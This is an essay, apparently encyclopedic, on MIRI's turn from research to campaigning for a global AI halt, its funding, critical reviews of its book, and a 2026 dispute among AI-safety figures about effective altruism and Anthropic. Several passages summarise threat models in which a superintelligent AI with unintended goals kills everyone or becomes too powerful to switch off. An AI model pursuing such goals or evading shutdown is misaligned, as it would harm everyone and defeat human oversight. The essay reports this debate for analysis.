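Events in 2023 made MIRI more hopeful about politics. At the start of 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made them gloomier about how much time was left, but that ordinary people had reacted to warnings about extinction more sensibly than MIRI had predicted. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new AI training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

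One of those guests was Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive that October. In his written statement, he told the senators that alignment was probably solvable in principle, perhaps after several generations of work, but that humanity was nowhere near solving it.

MIRI therefore put policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If they would not, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI thought that such efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

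The decision had critics inside and outside MIRI. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, added a dissent to the update, arguing that research was what MIRI did best. She wanted it to produce technical evidence for regulators and AI companies, and expected more from influencing the companies' decision-makers than from regulation in the next one to three years. A commenter on the update objected to its pessimism, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter argued that a field stuck on a wrong idea can look hopeless shortly before someone solves the problem, as when physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that light supposedly travelled through, until Einstein did without it.

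That is a good argument against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect a solution by any particular date, and MIRI thought time was short. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of its researchers predicted artificial general intelligence within ten years, and the median prediction was nine years. Soares and Yudkowsky went further than some colleagues. They thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans smarter.

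In May 2024, MIRI (2024) summed up the aim of its communications as "Shut it Down" and argued that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would be enough. It hired writers and set up a team to study how governments could carry out a halt. US charity law limits how much MIRI can lobby, so it also works with organisations that can lobby more freely. In 2025 the governance team compared four ways governments might handle advanced AI, concluded that only a halt was acceptably safe, and drafted an international agreement to bring one about. Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September.

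The campaign grew in 2026. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will stay for the argument about extinction. In The Hill, a Washington newspaper, MIRI also called for the US government to lead a global halt. In October, Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026) reported that Soares thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left.

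### Who paid for the campaign

Donors gave most of the campaign's early money before it began. Their gifts included one in 2021 from the anonymous Ethereum investor who heads MIRI's list of contributors and, according to Longterm Wiki, some Ethereum from Vitalik Buterin. MIRI postponed a fundraiser planned for 2024 because it still had just over two years of reserves.

People who had given to a research institute ended up paying for a political campaign. They may well have approved, since most of them knew, or could have read, how little hope Yudkowsky had left. But when MIRI ran a fundraiser in December 2025, its first since 2019, it wrote in *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser* that it didn't know how many past funders would support the new work.

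The fundraiser and two large gifts that followed in early 2026 brought in about $16.3 million:

| Donor | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | 61% |
| One anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| About 350 donors to the fundraiser | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, matching those donors | $1.6 million | 10% |

More than half of the 350 donors were new to MIRI, although the returning donors gave more. The fundraiser still fell well short of its $6 million target. MIRI gave the weak cryptocurrency market as one possible reason, because its crypto-linked donors have given the most in boom years. After the two later gifts, MIRI's reserves were roughly three times as large.

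MIRI's middle estimate of its 2026 budget was $8 million, up from about $7.1 million spent in 2025. It allotted about $3.2 million to outreach, $2.6 million to operations and $2.3 million to research, by then largely on governance. The communications team had about seven full-time staff, counting Soares and Yudkowsky, and MIRI planned to hire more. MIRI made its budget estimates before the $12.9 million from Moskovitz and the anonymous donor arrived, so its actual spending may be higher. Producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

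Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears to have made a grant to MIRI since February 2020. In mid-2025 Open Philanthropy still listed the grant from that month as its latest to MIRI. MIRI named neither funder when it thanked its 2026 donors. Oliver Habryka wrote in late 2024 that MIRI could not get money from Open Philanthropy, and in the same comment he complained about its party politics. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have confirmed his claim, and Luke Muehlhauser's warning against guessing the reasons for its decisions applies here too.

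Although Moskovitz had complained about the rationalist community in 2024, two years later he gave $10 million to MIRI, which the community's central figure had helped to found. MIRI did not publish his reasons. He had said that he would accept trouble for causes he felt strongly about, giving AI safety as an example, and a personal gift involves nobody at Coefficient Giving. Measured by funding, MIRI was closer to Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, in 2026 than in 2022, when it was getting no new grants from his money.

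Ordinary effective altruists were harder to convince. One of them, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the movement's forum, asked which past projects had succeeded, how MIRI knew, and what each had cost. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI wants donors who will pay for a range of odd experiments, most of which will fail, without a full justification of each. The employee acknowledged that donors on the forum overwhelmingly do want such justification, and said MIRI posted there for the few exceptions and because the two communities share so much history.

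This is close to the "hits-based giving" that Open Philanthropy had used to defend its grants to MIRI. But the questioner reasonably replied that other organisations change their plans just as freely and still explain their results to donors. The employee named some successes, including the book, but most of the evidence for them was that staff felt they were successes.

### The book and MacAskill's review

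*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Soares and Yudkowsky argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than writing their goals by hand. Training can leave a system with preferences that its makers never intended, much as evolution produced people who love ice cream. A superintelligence with such preferences, they say, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Engineers could not learn from the mistake, because methods tested only on weaker systems would have to work the first time on one that nobody could stop. Soares and Yudkowsky want it to be illegal everywhere for companies to keep developing AI as they have been.

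William MacAskill reviewed the book on Twitter. He thought the proposed ban was "extremely unlikely to happen", could do harm, and distracted from technical and political measures that people could take now. He argued that if the leading companies stopped, slower ones would catch up, so more companies would be racing if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment.

MacAskill also thought the book skipped the most important period, between AI about as capable as people and AI far beyond them. He pictures people first learning to control a system slightly below human level, then using it to help control a slightly better one, and so on. Suppose this takes ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success. If failure at any step is fatal, the chance of getting through all ten is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). If people can notice and repair a failure at any of the first eight, only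 a failure at the last two is fatal, and the chance rises to about 90 per cent. MacAskill's argument depends on most failures being repairable. Yudkowsky replies that even a gradual approach has a final step that people must get right on the first attempt.

MacAskill suggested that people might survive a superintelligence with bad goals if it kept its promises and disliked risk, because it might prefer a deal to a fight. He answered the objection that such deals might be impossible by saying that the right response was to make sure they were possible. Bensinger was astonished that MacAskill had not concluded that nobody should build such a system.

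Effective altruists did not all share MacAskill's opinion of the book, and they also argued about a harsher review. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book offers almost no evidence from real AI systems. They founded the AI company Mechanize and criticise the AI safety movement, so they don't speak for effective altruism, but a user of its forum who liked the piece reposted it there. Their case for gradual improvement resembles MacAskill's. They argued that AI systems will pass through a stage when they are too powerful to switch off like a tool but can't take over the world, as Microsoft is now, and that people can find and fix problems during that stage. One reader replied that the worst behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so the current lack of evidence is not very reassuring. Another thought such reviews were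 needed because so many effective altruists believed the book.

Some readers suspected that MIRI had reached its conclusion before it knew what kind of AI people would build. Under the fundraiser post, one reader quoted Clara Collier's review in Asterisk Magazine, which noted that Yudkowsky had once doubted that neural networks had much potential, and that MIRI's argument had hardly changed since they came to dominate the field. The MIRI employee answered that the argument never depended on the type of AI, just as anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. The comparison is of limited help, because people can base that prediction on Stockfish's enormous record of wins, and there is no such record for a superintelligence.

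### What would readers think MacAskill believed?

In a post responding to the review, Bensinger guessed that MacAskill's wider views were that alignment was going well, that the leading companies were sensible, and that the world should advance AI as fast as possible. Buck Shlegeris thought this was a ridiculous caricature and wrote to ask whether Bensinger had really misunderstood. Bensinger later published their conversation.

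According to Shlegeris, MacAskill puts the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5 per cent and considers that far too high. He also finds the AI companies reckless and incompetent given the stakes. MacAskill is more hopeful than MIRI because he expects things to turn out better even if people are careless, not because he expects them to be careful. Shlegeris thought MIRI's staff often missed this distinction and mistook a reason why things will probably be fine for a plan meant to guarantee it.

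The two also disagreed about one sentence, "I think the risk of misaligned AI takeover is enormously important." Shlegeris considered it a plain statement of concern. Bensinger had barely noticed it, and said a person could politely use those words about a risk of one in 10,000. He admitted that he had been too confident and should have asked MacAskill questions instead of guessing. But he still expected most readers of the review, which he said had over a hundred thousand views, to be misled as he had been. Shlegeris disagreed, and reported that AI models he had given Bensinger's summary also rated it inaccurate and unfair.

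Neither Shlegeris nor Bensinger had asked any readers. Judging by the quoted passages, Shlegeris is right that the review does not justify saying that MacAskill was unworried or wanted a race, but Bensinger is also right that someone who read only those passages would not learn that MacAskill might support a slowdown. Habryka took a position between theirs. He thought that MacAskill's words, read literally, rejected any law against companies charging ahead, which would be a crazy view. But he guessed that MacAskill had meant to reject only an immediate global ban with crude rules, such as a limit of eight advanced chips per owner. MacAskill had not confirmed any of these interpretations anywhere Bensinger could see.

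Shlegeris also blamed the book. It could have argued that the danger justifies monitoring powerful computers and preparing to slow down, and many effective altruists would have agreed. It instead emphasised that disaster is overwhelmingly likely, so he thought reviewers were entitled to attack that claim. Bensinger accepted this but wanted those reviewers to also tell the public where they agreed with the book.

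### Where the two sides differ

| Question | MIRI | Prominent effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is catastrophe? | Extremely likely unless governments suspend frontier AI research | MacAskill: about 5 per cent for a takeover, by Shlegeris's account. Karnofsky: reasonable estimates run from 10 to perhaps 50 per cent |
| Can technical work succeed in time? | Very unlikely without a halt | MacAskill: each generation of AI can help to make the next one safe |
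| Should governments agree to a halt? | Yes, as soon as possible | MacAskill: extremely unlikely and possibly harmful now. Shlegeris and Habryka think he would support some regulation |
| Should worried people work at AI companies? | Governments should stop the companies' frontier work | Karnofsky and Carlsmith took jobs at Anthropic |

Bensinger thought the difference in probability mattered much less than agreement on what governments should do. For some policies he is right. If a takeover would kill everyone, a 5 per cent chance of it means 400 million expected deaths, which is ample reason to monitor computing power and build an off switch. The difference matters more for an immediate halt. Suppose that an attempted halt has an even chance of working, and that success would halve the risk while failure would add two percentage points by helping careless companies catch up. On average,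 the attempt would cut a 90 per cent risk by 21.5 points but a 5 per cent risk by only a quarter of a point, so someone with the lower estimate could reasonably prefer to put the effort elsewhere.

The two sides are closer on whether a treaty is likely. MIRI said in 2024 that its policy work was unlikely to succeed, and its disagreement with MacAskill is mostly about whether anything else would work. Bensinger had earlier replied to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the US government to build superintelligence first. He argued that Aschenbrenner's plan needed several scientific breakthroughs on a deadline, whereas a treaty only needed governments to ban something, as they often do. MIRI has also collected statements by Chinese officials since 2017 in favour of international cooperation on AI. Such statements commit a government to very little, though, and a halt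 would require it to let others check its data centres.

People who share a low opinion of the AI companies still give different advice about them. Someone who thinks Anthropic is reckless could conclude that nobody should help it, or that it badly needs more careful staff. Supporters of the second view gained some evidence in June 2026, when Anthropic publicly favoured making it possible to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI. It is not known whether worried employees brought this about. MIRI reported the statement approvingly, then urged its supporters to ask their political representatives for an international halt.

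## The 2026 dispute over "Open-Phil-ish people"

In spring 2026, Bensinger wrote on Twitter about the beliefs of a whole group of people. Many people close to MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic joined the argument that followed, much of which was about who was in the group.

### Three habits

Bensinger had said he was only about 55 per cent confident that effective altruism had, on balance, made AI less dangerous. Somebody asked what the bad part was. Besides the money and staff that effective altruists had supplied to AI companies, he blamed a way of thinking and talking that he attributed to "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people". Apart from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, he named nobody. In his telling, the group had three habits:

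1. **Waiting for present evidence.** They expect AI to become vastly superhuman soon, but think a good scientist should worry only about dangers that are visible today. If someone argues that a new danger will appear later, or that a remedy will stop working, they answer that arguments about AI have a terrible record.
2. **An uneven burden of proof.** They want sceptics to prove that alignment is intractable, and until then they act as though everything is under control. With treaties they do the reverse, and assume that governments can't cooperate until someone proves that they can.
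3. **Playing down concern to keep influence.** They think people who fear AI should avoid sounding alarmed, so that they have allies and power when an important moment comes. They consider it rash to say that the moment has come.

Bensinger thought ordinary scientists in the same position might have done less harm. Engineers normally have to show that what they build is safe. Academics are often bad at political games and know it, so they tend to say what they think. He also argued that a society relies on experts who blurt out their views or at least have simple motives, such as wanting money or wanting the Democrats to win, and that it gets confused when many of its specialists shade the truth for complicated reasons.

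### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue. He said that, apart from Sam Bankman-Fried, he had not seen effective altruists lie much or be especially shy about their beliefs. According to Alexander, Karnofsky had written that he put the chance of doom at 50 per cent, and had said that if everyone thought as he did, "we would probably just pause AI development". Amodei had given a 25 per cent chance that "things go really, really badly" and had wished for another five to ten years before human-level AI.

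Amodei's reason for not slowing down was that he thought an agreement with China would be very hard to enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, the pace would depend on him and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he was confident the two of them could work it out. Alexander held roughly the same position, except that he would also try to negotiate with China.

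In Alexander's view, these people had been open about their fear, but they did not believe that every plan except a pause was hopeless, so they had not said that. He agreed that Open Philanthropy was careful about its wording but thought this was useful. He often met people who said his writing had made them take AI risk seriously after MIRI had put them off.

Alexander also complained about MIRI's conduct. He thought all the available plans were desperate and that people should pursue a portfolio of them. He wrote that most of the field was doing this well, while MIRI and some people from PauseAI, a protest movement that wants a halt to advanced AI, were trying to sabotage every plan except their own. He supported a pause in theory but felt like a "chump" for cooperating with MIRI, because he expected it to use any help it got to attack other safety advocates.

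### How loudly should a company warn people?

Bensinger wrote a long reply in which he conceded a little on treaties but nothing on candour. Alexander had called it glib to say that governments readily ban things, arguing that none had competently banned anything as valuable and far along as AI. Bensinger said he had only meant that a ban was hard but might be possible.

He did not think a few frank quotations from Amodei proved much. His test was whether Anthropic's average statement, weighted by how visible the company tried to make it, told an uninformed person how dangerous the situation was. If a chief executive warned of human extinction in an interview that reached 100,000 people, while the company's cheerful product announcements reached 10 million, anyone looking for the warning could find it, but it would make up only about 1 per cent of what the public heard.

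Amodei had given his 25 per cent figure in answer to a question on stage, and Bensinger thought that nobody outside the field would know what "really, really badly" meant. Amodei had spoken to lawmakers of the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks, although he expected very powerful AI within years. Bensinger also quoted the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Greenblatt thought the essay strongly implied that Anthropic could build powerful AI without unreasonable risk if it had a small lead to use for caution, a claim he did not believe.

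Bensinger's test is better than Alexander's for judging what the public learns. But like Alexander, he argued from chosen examples and did not work out the average.

Even a complete count would not have settled their disagreement, because Alexander and Bensinger were judging Anthropic by different standards. Alexander was pleased that the head of a leading AI company was telling policymakers to wake up. Bensinger agreed that Anthropic was more candid than OpenAI, but he believed that building something that endangers everyone is evil by default. He thought a company that does so anyway should put an urgent warning on its home page and ask visitors to write to their members of Congress.

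He also asked why Alexander thought Amodei was cooperating and MIRI was not. Amodei's essay had opened by attacking a view that looked a lot like MIRI's, calling its holders "quasi-religious". The question was fair, because if publicly criticizing an ally is a betrayal, Amodei had committed one too, though he did not name MIRI.

### Shlegeris's objection to the label

Buck Shlegeris thought that both posts gave a badly wrong picture of who believed what. He suspected that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours in total talking to Open Philanthropy's people about these subjects, and he wanted to know whom Bensinger meant. When Shlegeris thought of Open Philanthropy and AI, he thought of Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith, Lukas Finnveden and Tom Davidson, who had worked there on the danger of misaligned AI around 2022. None of the five still worked for the funder. He went through the three habits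 and gave different answers for these five and for Anthropic's leaders:

| Habit | The five former staff | Anthropic's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for present evidence | No. They had spent years thinking through dangers from future AI | Yes, in a simplified form |
| An uneven burden of proof | No | A somewhat reasonable accusation |
| Playing down concern to keep influence | No. He had never felt any pressure from them to do it | Not really. They don't see themselves as coordinating with other people worried about AI |

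The published record supports him on the first habit. The reports by Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith and Cotra's 2022 essay on AI takeover are all long arguments about systems that nobody had yet built. There is less evidence on the third habit. After some readers doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees often criticised the leading AI companies, a staff member posted a collection of examples, but these can't show how common such criticism was.

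Shlegeris also thought the former staff and Amodei had different fears. He believed that Amodei sincerely put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5 per cent, that the former staff generally put it higher, and that Amodei was badly wrong. This is compatible with Amodei's 25 per cent figure, because a future can go really badly in other ways. Alexander agreed with much of this but thought Amodei saw a fairly high risk of something like a permanent dictatorship. So Alexander's best quotation shows that Amodei is very worried, but not that he shares MIRI's worry.

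Shlegeris saw one way Bensinger could still be right, which was if the former staff privately held the views Bensinger described but denied them in public. People would then have to judge from confusing private evidence. Shlegeris talked to the former staff regularly and did not expect that evidence to support Bensinger.

He was almost as critical of Alexander. He said that MIRI spent nearly all its effort warning about AI and arguing for pauses, and very little attacking other advocates. He also said that most of Amodei's audience had never heard of MIRI and simply found catastrophe implausible, so he did not think MIRI had made them less receptive to Amodei. Someone familiar with how PauseAI's British branch worked said it spent essentially no time thinking about other safety advocates. This person also noted that MIRI's book calls researchers who try to understand the inside of AI models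 "heroes", while expressing doubt that they will succeed in time.

### Habryka's answer

Oliver Habryka thought Shlegeris had defended the wrong people. Bensinger had written about Amodei and a cluster around him, and Shlegeris had replied with a list of people who no longer had any authority at the funder. Habryka agreed that Bensinger had exaggerated, but thought the description was reasonably accurate for Anthropic's leaders and guessed that it also fitted Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Between them, these people had much of the authority over the movement. Habryka had come to think that people a level below the leaders held more reasonable views, but that those views had surprisingly little effect on priorities.

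A commenter replied that many of Bensinger's complaints were about the past, when people such as Karnofsky were in charge, and doubted that Berger expected vastly superhuman AI soon. Habryka answered that Berger thought it could well happen but considered it improper to speculate without data, which was close to the first habit. Neither quoted Berger.

Habryka also said that Karnofsky had sounded more like Bensinger's description ten years earlier, and Cotra a few years earlier. Someone who didn't remember Cotra sounding that way asked ChatGPT to search her writings for the first and third habits, and concluded that it had found neither. The closest match was a set of caveats, such as her statements that her forecasting report did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view and that she did not want people to share it widely yet.

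Habryka then had ChatGPT rewrite the habits in neutral language that somebody might endorse. With the new wording, it found a partial match for the first habit and a strong one for the third. One piece of evidence was a podcast in which Cotra mentioned a concern that a slick, official-looking report might attract more people to building powerful AI. Habryka agreed that this example was largely irrelevant. He was about 75 per cent confident that better examples existed in writing, but thought they would take a long time to find.

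The two results differ because the neutral wording sets a lower standard. It covers anyone who chooses a message carefully to keep credibility and allies, which would include most people who have tried to persuade a government. MIRI's staff also shared the worry that Cotra mentioned on the podcast. The charge against Cotra is based only on Habryka's recollection until someone produces the better examples.

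Another commenter asked why Berger's views should matter to a strategy that others had worked out years earlier, and pointed out that organisations can change greatly when senior staff leave. The commenter had also assumed that Moskovitz's break with the rationalists had little to do with that strategy. Habryka thought the two were closely related, because both came from a wish common among the movement's leaders to gain and keep power. He said he had predicted something like Moskovitz's withdrawal without knowing Moskovitz's beliefs.

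### Does over half the movement's safety talent work at Anthropic?

Another person objected that grouping effective altruists with Anthropic's leaders was misleading, since the two were distinct despite sharing some ideas. Habryka answered that "more than 50% of the talent-weighted safety people in EA" worked for Anthropic. "Talent-weighted" means that more capable people count for more. He also cited Karnofsky's job there and marriage to one of its founders. He thought few common relationships make people defer as much as employment does, so the company's opinions spread through the movement.

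When a sceptic asked where the number came from, Habryka replied, "IDK, I counted them?" He had made spreadsheets over several years, checked the number with other people and settled on about 55 per cent. By a plain count of full-time safety staff, Anthropic's share was well above half, but he thought this overcounted. The sceptic doubted the estimate, especially if it was meant to include people who were not technical researchers. Habryka gave neither the names nor the weights, so readers could not check it.

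An invented example shows how much the choices matter. If Anthropic employed 200 of the 350 people on a list, its share would be 57 per cent. Adding 100 omitted people who work elsewhere on policy, grants and communications would lower the share to 44 per cent. Then counting each Anthropic employee as one and a half people would raise it to 55 per cent.

People had a similar argument about METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Someone who hires for METR said that only two or three of its employees had done full-time technical safety work before joining. A critic listed 14 people on its staff who had been involved in the field for years as researchers, students, fellows or grantmakers. The person from METR went through the list and replied that most had never held a full-time technical safety job. Both were probably right about most of the names, because the critic was counting any long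 involvement in the field and the person from METR was counting only full-time technical jobs.

During that argument, the person from METR also named 30 people at Anthropic with several years' experience of technical safety work, expected to be wrong about two of them, and guessed that there were about as many borderline cases. This makes it plausible that Anthropic is the largest employer of such people, but it doesn't show what share of them work there, because nobody listed everyone who works elsewhere. One participant pointed out that the British government's AI Security Institute was much larger than METR.

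A deeper problem is that Habryka used the estimate to show that Anthropic and effective altruism belong together, but to count the "safety people in EA" he first had to decide which Anthropic employees were effective altruists. Someone who spent five years on a safety team at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic may never have had anything to do with the movement. If the spreadsheet includes everyone who works on safety, the argument is partly circular.

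The sceptic also applied Habryka's reasoning to Habryka's own circle. A former head of MIRI had gone to work at Open Philanthropy, and Habryka had a close personal tie there, so by the same logic the funder and the hardcore rationalists were one group. This answers the point about Karnofsky's marriage well, but it is less effective against the point about employment, because one former MIRI director at the funder is a much weaker tie than half of a movement's researchers at one company. In another discussion, an Anthropic employee said that owning shares in the company hardly affected what they argued for inside it, but that people's social and professional surroundings distorted their judgement far more. That gives Habryka some support, though it does not show that employees adopt Amodei's opinions in particular.

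### What Bensinger and Alexander took back

Bensinger apologised to Shlegeris for the phrase that had started the argument, calling it "needlessly confusing and sloppy". He had mixed the current views of Amodei and a few other leaders with wider tendencies that he traced to choices the movement's leaders made years ago. He had also put sarcastic criticism into what looked like a summary of other people's beliefs. He had first written the post as a quick reply in an existing conversation, then published it separately without the context.

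He wrote that he had not meant to criticise everyone who had worked at Open Philanthropy. He already thought that many of its ordinary staff had very reasonable views, and the comments from Shlegeris and Habryka made him more confident. But he still believed that his criticism of the movement's culture was substantially correct, though he was unsure how to divide the blame between people around Open Philanthropy, people around Oxford, and MIRI and the rationalists. He still called Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI a disaster.

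Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had noticed that several of MIRI's communications staff seemed to be doing this, and had assumed that anything enough of them said seriously was more or less an official statement. Yudkowsky told him that it wasn't, and Alexander apologised. Bensinger writes on his LessWrong profile that his posts reflect his own views and "not necessarily" MIRI's, but adds that he and MIRI agree about an awful lot.

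Alexander was willing to narrow his complaint to PauseAI, Bensinger and perhaps Yudkowsky, but any word he could think of for them also covered people he liked. Bensinger had much the same problem, as each had used an organisation's name for a pattern he had noticed in a few people.

### Cooperation and sabotage

Habryka was much angrier with Alexander than with Bensinger. He wrote that Alexander's reply made him unsure whether he wanted to keep working in the field. He thought the funder had punished people who spoke bluntly, including by cutting off Lightcone, and that Alexander had then accused those people of sabotage. He called this "gaslighting". Others objected to the word, which originally meant a deliberate attempt to drive someone mad, and thought Alexander was being honest, even if he was wrong or had lost his temper.

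A commenter named Zack used a simple game to try to explain why both sides felt cheated. Two players each name a number from 0 to 100. If the numbers add up to 100 or less, each player gets that percentage of a pie. If they add up to more, neither gets anything. If one player asks for 35, the other does best by asking for 65, because 66 would leave both with nothing and 64 would leave some of the pie unclaimed. Against 65, the first player can't do better than 35. But any other pair that adds up to 100, such as 50 and 50, is just as stable, so the game doesn't show which split is fair.

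In a real quarrel the players also measure the pie differently, and each thinks the other has taken too much. Zack said either of them can then threaten to destroy the pie. He thought Alexander had done this by saying he might withhold support from MIRI's campaign, and Habryka by saying he might quit. Habryka accepted that there was a little truth in this, but said he was mostly just tired, and that this would not change if Alexander admitted he was wrong.

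One commenter objected to the idea of a portfolio itself, arguing that some safety work can make matters worse. Suppose an AI system has one obvious fault and another that few people understand. The company can't release the system while the obvious fault remains. If researchers fix that fault, the company releases the system with the hidden one still in it. The commenter therefore preferred a pause, or work that exposes hidden problems.

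Someone replied that companies rarely hold back a product because of an unsolved safety problem, so few problems fit the description. If so, most safety work does not have this effect, and the portfolio is still defensible. But the exchange shows that a person can oppose another group's plan because they think it is dangerous, without wanting to force anyone to adopt their own.

An adviser who briefs European policymakers thought everybody was arguing about something secondary. The adviser estimated that about 2 per cent of the policymakers they dealt with knew enough about the danger to have an opinion. Another 10 per cent or so had heard of it, mostly from people who dismissed it, and the remaining 88 per cent had never discussed it. These figures are one person's impressions, but if they are roughly right, the number of people explaining the danger matters more than whether those people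 sound like Bensinger or Alexander.

### The quarrel of 2024

Habryka had argued for a narrower grouping in 2024, after a LessWrong essay described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its usual plans would give its own members power, whatever their motives. One commenter wanted to limit the claim to the Bay Area. Habryka thought even that was too broad, because Lightcone and MIRI were very separate from Open Philanthropy and Constellation, a centre in Berkeley where many AI safety researchers work.

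The essay's author compared this with an Episcopalian who tells an atheist that Episcopalians and Baptists have nothing to do with each other. The atheist sees two churches with similar aims, overlapping friendships and many of the same policies, and is not much impressed that they argue about theology or have different donors. (Another reader objected to the analogy at length. Conservative Anglicans and Baptists worship differently and run their churches differently, but the reader agreed that they belong to the same wider conservative Christian world.)

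Habryka answered that Lightcone sought little power and that MIRI probably didn't seek much either. He said neither shared a power base with most of the effective altruists who worked on alignment in Berkeley. As evidence, he mentioned that Open Philanthropy could not fund Lightcone at all. He agreed that treating them all as one power base would have made sense a few years earlier, but thought much had changed after FTX collapsed.

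The author suggested judging such cases by how fiercely the groups fight and by how many policies they share. They were close on policy, since nearly all of them wanted governments to take AI risk seriously and many supported regulation. Habryka said that some of them were trying to "eradicate" each other, which the author called massive hyperbole.

Habryka then revealed that he had taken steps meant to make the effective altruism community "shut down or disappear". He had circulated a critical memo at a meeting of the movement's leaders in 2023, argued that various people should lose their jobs, and urged outsiders to reconsider their ties with the movement. He had spent about 40 per cent of his time on reform for a year and a half before giving up on it. At least one reader became less inclined to group Lightcone with the others. On his profile on the movement's forum, which he has left,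 Habryka writes that effective altruism at large is probably doing great harm, though he considers many of its principles important.

They also disagreed about OpenAI. Habryka offered it as a clear case of a separate power base, since effective altruists had once sat on its board but had little influence over the company. The author was less sure, because safety-minded staff had done some of OpenAI's best work on making AI more capable, and Altman had been the most prominent person calling for large-scale regulation. To an outsider, it might have looked as though OpenAI and the safety community had been building a power base together and then failed to keep it.

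### Applying the four tests

The speakers in both years mostly agreed about who worked where and who had paid whom. They reached different groupings because they gave weight to different tests of membership:

| Speaker | Grouping | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2026 | Amodei with "Open-Phil-ish people" | Shared beliefs |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | Open Philanthropy's former AI staff apart from Anthropic's leaders | Shared beliefs, checked person by person |
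| Alexander, 2026 | Amodei just outside the movement | Shared beliefs |
| Habryka, 2026 | Anthropic with the movement and its main funder | People, especially jobs and authority |
| The essay's author, 2024 | Lightcone and MIRI with Open Philanthropy and Constellation | People and shared policies |
| Habryka, 2024 | Lightcone and MIRI apart from the other two | Money and open conflict |

Hardly anyone in the 2026 dispute judged membership by how people described themselves. Nobody settled the matter by asking whether Amodei or Berger called himself an effective altruist, perhaps because they all thought influence mattered more than the label.

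Habryka treated personal ties as decisive in 2026 and as unimportant in 2024. Those positions are consistent if his concern is who defers to whom. He believes that much of the movement defers to Anthropic, while Lightcone openly opposes its former funder. But then he needs evidence of deference, which a count of employees doesn't provide.

Alexander is a poor example for Habryka, who offered him as proof that people outside the company also defer to it and treat it as effective altruism's representative. People don't usually talk about someone whose judgement they defer to the way Alexander talked about Amodei. He described Amodei's worldview as "next door to our movement's", and Amodei as something between a friend, an ally of convenience and a negotiating partner. He thought Amodei might become a full ally or, if the movement alienated him, an enemy.

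Some of the dispute disappears when specific people are named instead of grouped under labels such as "Open-Phil-ish people". Nobody produced good evidence that Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith, Finnveden or Davidson had refused in recent years to think about future dangers, and Bensinger said he had not been thinking mainly of Karnofsky's public statements. Alexander no longer claimed that MIRI had a policy of attacking its allies.

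Some of the remaining disagreements would be easy to settle. Berger could say whether Habryka has guessed his views correctly. Habryka could look for the passages by Cotra that he remembers and publish his spreadsheet, along with the rules he used to decide whom to include. It is harder to find out whether Anthropic's employees defer to Amodei, because people who agree with their employer may have taken the job for that reason.

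Shlegeris, Alexander and Bensinger would still disagree about Amodei himself. Shlegeris thinks Amodei is honest about his beliefs but that the beliefs are indefensible. Alexander thinks Amodei has handled his uncertainty fairly well and is better than the people who might otherwise run a leading AI company. Bensinger thinks someone who sees a 25 per cent chance of disaster in his own industry should be doing far more to alarm the public.

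## How politicians, critics and companies use the EA label, 2023 to 2026

The people who quarrelled in spring 2026 mostly knew one another and could correct each other's mistakes. Politicians, reporters and academics usually know the movement less well, and they apply the EA label to many more people. Since 2023 they have used it for congressional staff, companies racing to build AI and campaigners who want the race to stop. Some of those people say the label doesn't fit.

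### The policy fellows

Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon suggested that the fellows were steering policymakers' attention towards the danger of an AI apocalypse and away from other problems, and that this focus might suit the leading AI companies.

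The Horizon Institute for Public Service, then about a year old, ran the fellowship programme. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described it as a way to supply government with people who understand technology. Horizon trains the fellows and helps them find placements of one or two years, for example with a Senate committee or the Defense Department. Most had a background in AI or biotechnology. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

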